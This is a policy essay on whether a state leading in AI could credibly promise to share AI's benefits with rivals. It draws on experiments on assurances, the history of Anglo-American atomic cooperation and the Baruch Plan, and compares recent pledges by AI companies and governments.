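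The penalty may also be narrower than a loss of trust suggests. Takei found that participants were still willing to work with a country after they had stopped believing its promises. On four other measures of reputation, only three of eight comparisons showed a clear loss, and none showed that China suffered more than Japan. The evidence about voters at home is no stronger. One experiment found that Americans disapprove of a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, but Takei and Paolino could not reproduce the result in 2023.

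Stronger states' assurances have sometimes failed. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will spare it punishment. Bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme is the main example. Targets that expect punishment whether or not they comply look for reassurance before they concede anything.

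Cebul and colleagues collect several other cases. When American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao Zedong concluded that the United States had aggressive aims and dismissed its later promises of restraint. In 2002 and 2003, the Bush administration demanded that Saddam Hussein disarm but would not promise to leave him in power if he did. Muammar Gaddafi, by contrast, obtained assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him, and began dismantling Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later, the United States joined a military intervention against his government.

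Because scholars chose these cases to illustrate the problem, the cases cannot show how often assurances fail, but they do show how an AI leader could undermine its own offer. For example, it might restrict chip exports to press a rival into accepting its lead, while promising to supply chips afterwards. The better the restrictions work, the more clearly the rival sees that the leader could impose them again. The Libyan case is a warning especially for a rival that would have to close its AI programme before receiving its share.

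### Promises from a state whose power is growing

Two studies examine situations closer to that of a leading AI state. *Rising Power on the Mind* (Tingley 2017) presented participants with disputes in which the United States was either gaining or losing power relative to an opponent. When the United States was declining, a larger shift in power made participants more worried about the opponent's credibility and more willing to use force, as the theory of commitment problems predicts. These effects were weaker if the two countries had publicly committed to the existing division of territory.

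Those commitments cost nothing to make, so in theory they should not have helped. Tingley attributes the result to a widespread belief that people and states should stick to what they have said. When the United States was the rising power, most participants did not want to exploit its new strength. Voters in a leading AI state might also be reluctant to break a promise. But they may find it easier to keep a promise about a border, which costs them nothing, than a promise to make yearly payments.

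Powers and Strange (2025), in *Can rising powers reassure?*, studied foreign aid and investment, which are closer to benefit sharing than territory is. They surveyed American think-tank and NGO staff, as well as members of the public, about a hypothetical, undemocratic rising power. Its aid and investment either followed or challenged international norms, and its government's statements either supported or challenged them. Conduct that followed the norms generally reduced the perceived threat more than friendly statements did. Statements helped a good deal more when the state's conduct matched them.

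A leading state that wants to reassure its rival should therefore start sharing before it asks the rival to believe its promise, and explain publicly what it is doing. The result does not show that larger gifts reassure people more, because Powers and Strange varied whether the aid respected the existing order, not how much it cost. Participants also judged whether the rising power was a threat, not whether its aid would continue.

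No experiment or dataset described here has tested a promise from a state about to become so strong that nobody could respond if it broke its word. Few such states have existed, but a survey could describe a hypothetical one. Half the participants might read that the leading state will always need foreign suppliers, and the other half that within five years it will need nobody. If a good record or a large deposit reassured both groups equally, the power shift problem would be less serious than the theory suggests.

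The choice of participants would matter too. Apart from the members of the Knesset, nearly everyone in these experiments was American, and in several scenarios they judged China. But the United States is the state most likely to make a promise to share AI benefits in the next few years, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

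## What sharing promises have cost their makers, from the atomic bomb to AI

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, which makes it the closest historical match for a dominant AI state. It had promised Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb, that their collaboration would continue after the war. In 1946 it also offered to put the technology under international control and share its peaceful uses with everyone. Congress ended the collaboration within a year of Japan's surrender, and the Soviet Union never accepted the offer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from this period for later technologies. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they show who bore the consequences when a dominant state changed its mind.

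### How Britain came to depend on an American promise

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before the United States did. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, British scientists set out the necessary steps in July 1941. President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, warned that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". A state falling behind in AI has the same reason to bargain early, before its research loses its value to the leader.

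Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had seen the danger in 1941. However much he trusted his neighbour, he wrote, "I am very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". He was describing a commitment problem between close allies, and did not think the Americans were insincere.

By 1943 Britain had little choice. That August, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which pooled the two countries' work and required each to get the other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, the terms for sharing knowledge provided for a full exchange of scientific research but left the design and operation of large plants to case-by-case arrangements.

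Britain got much weaker terms on the economic benefits. Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial advantages beyond what the American president considered "fair and just", so the president alone would decide the size of Britain's share.

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full military and commercial collaboration on atomic energy would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries chose to end it. The United States paid almost nothing up front for this promise, since it was building the atomic plants for its own use anyway. Clement Attlee, who succeeded Churchill in 1945, later argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war in return. His argument is only partly convincing, because Britain could not have built the plants in wartime.

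### A promise that almost nobody knew about

Roosevelt told no member of his government about the Hyde Park agreement, according to Brown, though a note on the British copy records that Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, received a copy to pass to Cherwell. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British, to whom Roosevelt had made the promise, for a copy. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the agreement that a trusted officer had flown out.

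Few people in Britain knew much more. Attlee recalled in Parliament that the War Cabinet had heard in 1943 that some agreement existed, but none of the details (Hansard, 1954). Churchill had addressed a telegram about it to the War Cabinet, but an official had crossed out the project's code name in red ink. Neither country's legislature ratified the Quebec Agreement, and the US Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

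By then Congress had made it illegal to keep the promise. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, made it a crime punishable by death to pass on "restricted data", including civilian information. Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced the bill, later said publicly that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements.

Churchill showed McMahon the text of the Quebec Agreement in January 1952. According to Hansard, he told Parliament two years later that McMahon had replied that the Act would never have passed if the committee had seen the agreement. This is thin evidence, because Churchill was in the middle of a party quarrel and was quoting a private remark by a man who had since died. News of a Soviet spy network in Canada, which broke while Congress was debating the bill, had also strengthened the opponents of sharing. Still, legislators could hardly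 weigh the consequences of breaking a promise they had never heard of, and a promise known to so few people could not create audience costs.

Truman's government had been backing away from the promise too. In November 1945, Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. When Attlee asked for help with plants to make plutonium, Truman replied that those words covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American negotiators also objected that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which could make it public. The secrecy that had made the original promise easy to give made it hard to renew in peacetime.

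### The penalty Britain could have imposed

Uranium gave Britain one strong means of retaliating. From July 1946, Britain and the United States split all new uranium ore equally. The British did not yet need most of their half, while the American bomb programme was running short. By late 1947 Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons. On paper, it could also still veto any American use of the bomb.

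The United States reopened negotiations because it wanted the ore. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that the under secretary of state, Robert Lovett, also wanted to scrap Britain's right of consent. Senator Arthur Vandenberg warned that if the talks failed, he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which was in economic crisis.

The British negotiators had orders not to give up a single pound of uranium, but they gave way. Under the agreement of January 1948, the United States got two years of the Belgian Congo's entire production and most of Britain's idle stockpile. The agreement also ended the right of consent. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, but Arneson acknowledges that even in those areas the Americans shared less than Britain wanted. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*,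 told the congressional atomic energy committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor".

The United States therefore ended collaboration in 1946 and got better terms in 1948. Lovett credited the better terms to frank argument about Western security, so it is unclear how much Vandenberg's threat mattered. But Britain clearly needed American money and protection more than the United States needed British uranium.

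A country that supplies a leading AI state should make the same comparison. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if the United States stopped sharing AI benefits, but the threat would be weak if the Dutch needed American protection and AI services more than the United States needed the machines. The leader may also stop depending on its supplier, as Lovett hoped the United States could by securing enough uranium to last until new techniques reduced its need for imports.

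### What Britain had achieved before sharing resumed

Britain's more effective response was to build its own bomb. In January 1947, with no international agreement in sight, a small group of ministers secretly approved the programme. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

In 1949 the Americans offered to make atomic bombs available for British use if Britain cut back its own programme. Britain refused to depend on another country for such important weapons. A rival may likewise refuse to close its AI laboratories in return for access to a leading state's models, even if it believes the offer.

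Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union shocked Americans by launching the satellite Sputnik. Congress then changed the law to allow exchanges of weapons data, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress, and only Britain qualified. The preamble of the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1958) notes that both countries had made such progress. When their weapons designers met in August 1958, the Americans described nine of their designs and the British seven. American officials concluded that some of the British advances would be useful to them.

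The United States thus resumed sharing once Britain needed much less help and had more to offer in return. The treaty has also lasted, although its original terms were looser than those agreed at Hyde Park, and the two governments extended it indefinitely in 2024. Each side shares weapons information only if it judges that doing so helps its own defence without unreasonable risk. Either could end the exchange of information after ten years by giving a year's notice. The Hyde Park agreement, which neither side was supposed to end alone, had lasted less than two years. The treaty most likely lasted longer because both sides gained from the exchange, so neither had much temptation to stop.

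The British bomb is hard to count as a punishment for the broken promise, since McMahon himself welcomed it as an addition to the West's power to deter the Soviet Union. An AI leader would have more to fear if a rival it had cheated resumed its own programme, but only if the rival could catch up. Britain had an important advantage in catching up because many of its leading scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and still had the knowledge they gained there after the Atomic Energy Act passed.

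### The Baruch Plan and who had to go first

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch's speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, which would control dangerous work and promote peaceful uses such as research and power. The main steps would come in this order:

1. Governments would adopt a treaty that created the authority and set punishments for violations, which no great power could veto.
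2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, bring them under its control, and take over the plants that could make bomb material.
3. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and give the authority its full knowledge of how to make them.

The United States would release some information and give up control of its atomic activities in stages, but it would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

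Baruch wanted this order because sharing first would reduce the warning that a country was making a bomb. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years. Once the basic information was widely known and the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might need only 12 months. A leading AI state that hands over model weights before inspectors are in place would similarly have less warning of misuse.

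The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. His worry was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs, and then trust the Americans to agree that the controls were adequate. Baruch also made the American contribution subject to his country's "constitutional processes", so Congress might have refused to complete it.

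The plan contained almost no costly signal. The United States offered some information up front but none of its bombs, and it tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll the following month. If it had refused to disarm at the end, other governments could have voted to punish it, but none could have forced the world's only nuclear power to comply. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed that summer, publicly showed that the United States was reluctant to share even with its allies.

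Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, according to a historical summary archived by the advocacy group ICAAD. Under this proposal, the United States would have had to give up its advantage before anyone knew whether inspections worked. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto over enforcement. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

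A costlier signal from the United States might have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence against costly signals, since the United States barely tried one and Stalin may have been impossible to persuade.

Trading concessions in small steps could have reduced the trust the two sides needed. In the running example, the rival would lose 50 if cheated. Suppose it gives up its position in five equal parts instead, and the leader delivers a fifth of the benefits after each. The rival then risks only 10 at a time. The leader's gain from cheating on any one step is 20 instead of 100, so a penalty of 20 is enough to deter it. This works only if the rival can still stop after being cheated and the steps are roughly equal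 in value.

Bombs are hard to trade in stages, because the United States would still have had a monopoly after destroying half of its stock. Money and computing time are much easier to divide. A leading AI state could start sharing them before its rival has made all its concessions, which Baruch's plan did not allow with bombs. Access to the single best model is closer to the atomic case, because the leader either hands it over or keeps it.

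### What companies have promised about AI

AI companies made some of the earliest promises to share AI's benefits. Dennis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2018 charter lists broadly distributed benefits as its first principle, and that Google DeepMind's stated mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Game theorists call statements like these cheap talk, because a company loses nothing by making them and little by breaking them. It can rewrite its charter or claim that it keeps its promise simply by selling its products widely.

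OpenAI once had a stronger commitment. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, and any profit above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit parent. This tied the company's hands only while the cap stayed in place. OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring in October 2025, before it had made enough profit to reach it.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company after the restructuring. This stake is much better than a charter principle, because the foundation already owns the shares and they rise in value with the company. But the foundation is American and chooses how to spend its money, so other countries have no claim on it. The US government could also restrict what the foundation sends abroad.

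Another option is the Windfall Clause, which *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives as an example of deliberate sharing. A company that adopted it would commit in advance to giving away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. Like the profit cap, it would cost a company little to accept while those profits were still hypothetical. It would tie the company's hands only if an outsider could enforce it and the company could not cancel it alone.

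### What states have offered

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which helps American companies sell packages of chips, models and applications abroad. The government can support these sales with loans and other financing. The programme's stated purpose is to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology. Customers get something useful, but they pay for it, and the programme includes no promise to keep supplying them if American interests change. It is therefore worth very little as a sharing promise. The financing is at most a small sunk cost, since the government expects its loans to be repaid.

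China has made a more explicit offer to share. At a conference in Shanghai the same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and said that China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. China has also offered those countries training in AI, and the courses already held are a real but modest sunk cost. Such an organisation could tie China's hands if its rules gave members an enforceable right to Chinese technology, but Li's proposal created no such right.

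Chinese companies have gone further than their government's offers by publishing the weights of strong models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and they cannot take those weights back. But they had commercial reasons to publish, and publishing one model does not commit them to publishing the next.

Wiaterek and Snoeij see AI benefit sharing, much like foreign aid, as a way for the United States and China to compete for influence. This competition can protect recipients for a while, because a country disappointed by one power can turn to the other. They also suggest that India could use its large market to demand better terms from AI companies. Both kinds of pressure would weaken if one state became dominant, since recipients would have no comparable alternative supplier.

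Formal agreements do not guarantee a share either. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that, despite several international agreements on the subject, poorer countries have usually failed to get the promised benefits when researchers in richer countries use poorer countries' genetic resources to make products for pandemics.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious bargain in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, then offer the benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. Its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same terms than by competing. The order resembles Baruch's, because other countries would give their support while the coalition still needed it and receive most of the benefits later. The bargain is only a proposal, since Amodei cannot promise it on behalf of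 any government.

Amodei compared the idea to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is more encouraging than the wartime agreements. Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that he had always been sure the United States would not find it worthwhile to keep a commercial monopoly on atomic energy. A dominant AI state might likewise share some benefits because it gains from doing so. But Eisenhower made his offer ten years after the Quebec Agreement, when the Soviet Union and Britain already had bombs, and he chose what to share.

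More recently, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the development of AI. It calls for democratic countries to coordinate the slowdown and to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic also plans to admit outside evaluators. This commitment could make it harder for the company to hide its best models, but it gives nobody a right to use them.

The table sorts these pledges and offers by what they cost.

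| Pledge or offer | What its maker paid up front | Who could punish a breach | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | Nothing | Staff and customers, if they cared enough | Cheap talk |
| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns (2019–2025) | Nothing | Courts and regulators, while the cap was in force | Tied hands, since removed |
| The OpenAI Foundation's stake | About 26% of the company | Courts and regulators, if the company tried to take it back | Mostly a sunk cost |
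| American AI Exports Program | Financing for some exports | Foreign customers, by buying elsewhere | A commercial offer, with at most a small sunk cost |
| China's offers to developing countries | The cost of training courses | Recipients, by turning to the United States | Cheap talk and a small sunk cost |
| China's 2025 proposal for a world AI body | Nothing | Nobody, because a proposal creates no duties | Cheap talk |
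| Amodei's 2024 proposal | Nothing | Nobody, because no government made the promise | Not yet a promise |

None of these binds a state to share after it becomes dominant, and none is a returnable deposit. The strongest of them concern a company, which remains subject to its government's laws.

The newest government declarations are more about controlling AI than sharing its benefits. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A treaty that would let an international body punish the United States for failing to share seems very unlikely under his administration.

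Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. It shows how little an unwritten commitment ties a leader's hands, although it was not a promise to share. Either government could later give a narrower account of what it had agreed, as Truman did with a memorandum he had signed. Truman's officials could at least ask the British for a photograph of the Hyde Park text, but outsiders who wanted to hold Trump or Xi to this agreement would have no published wording to cite.
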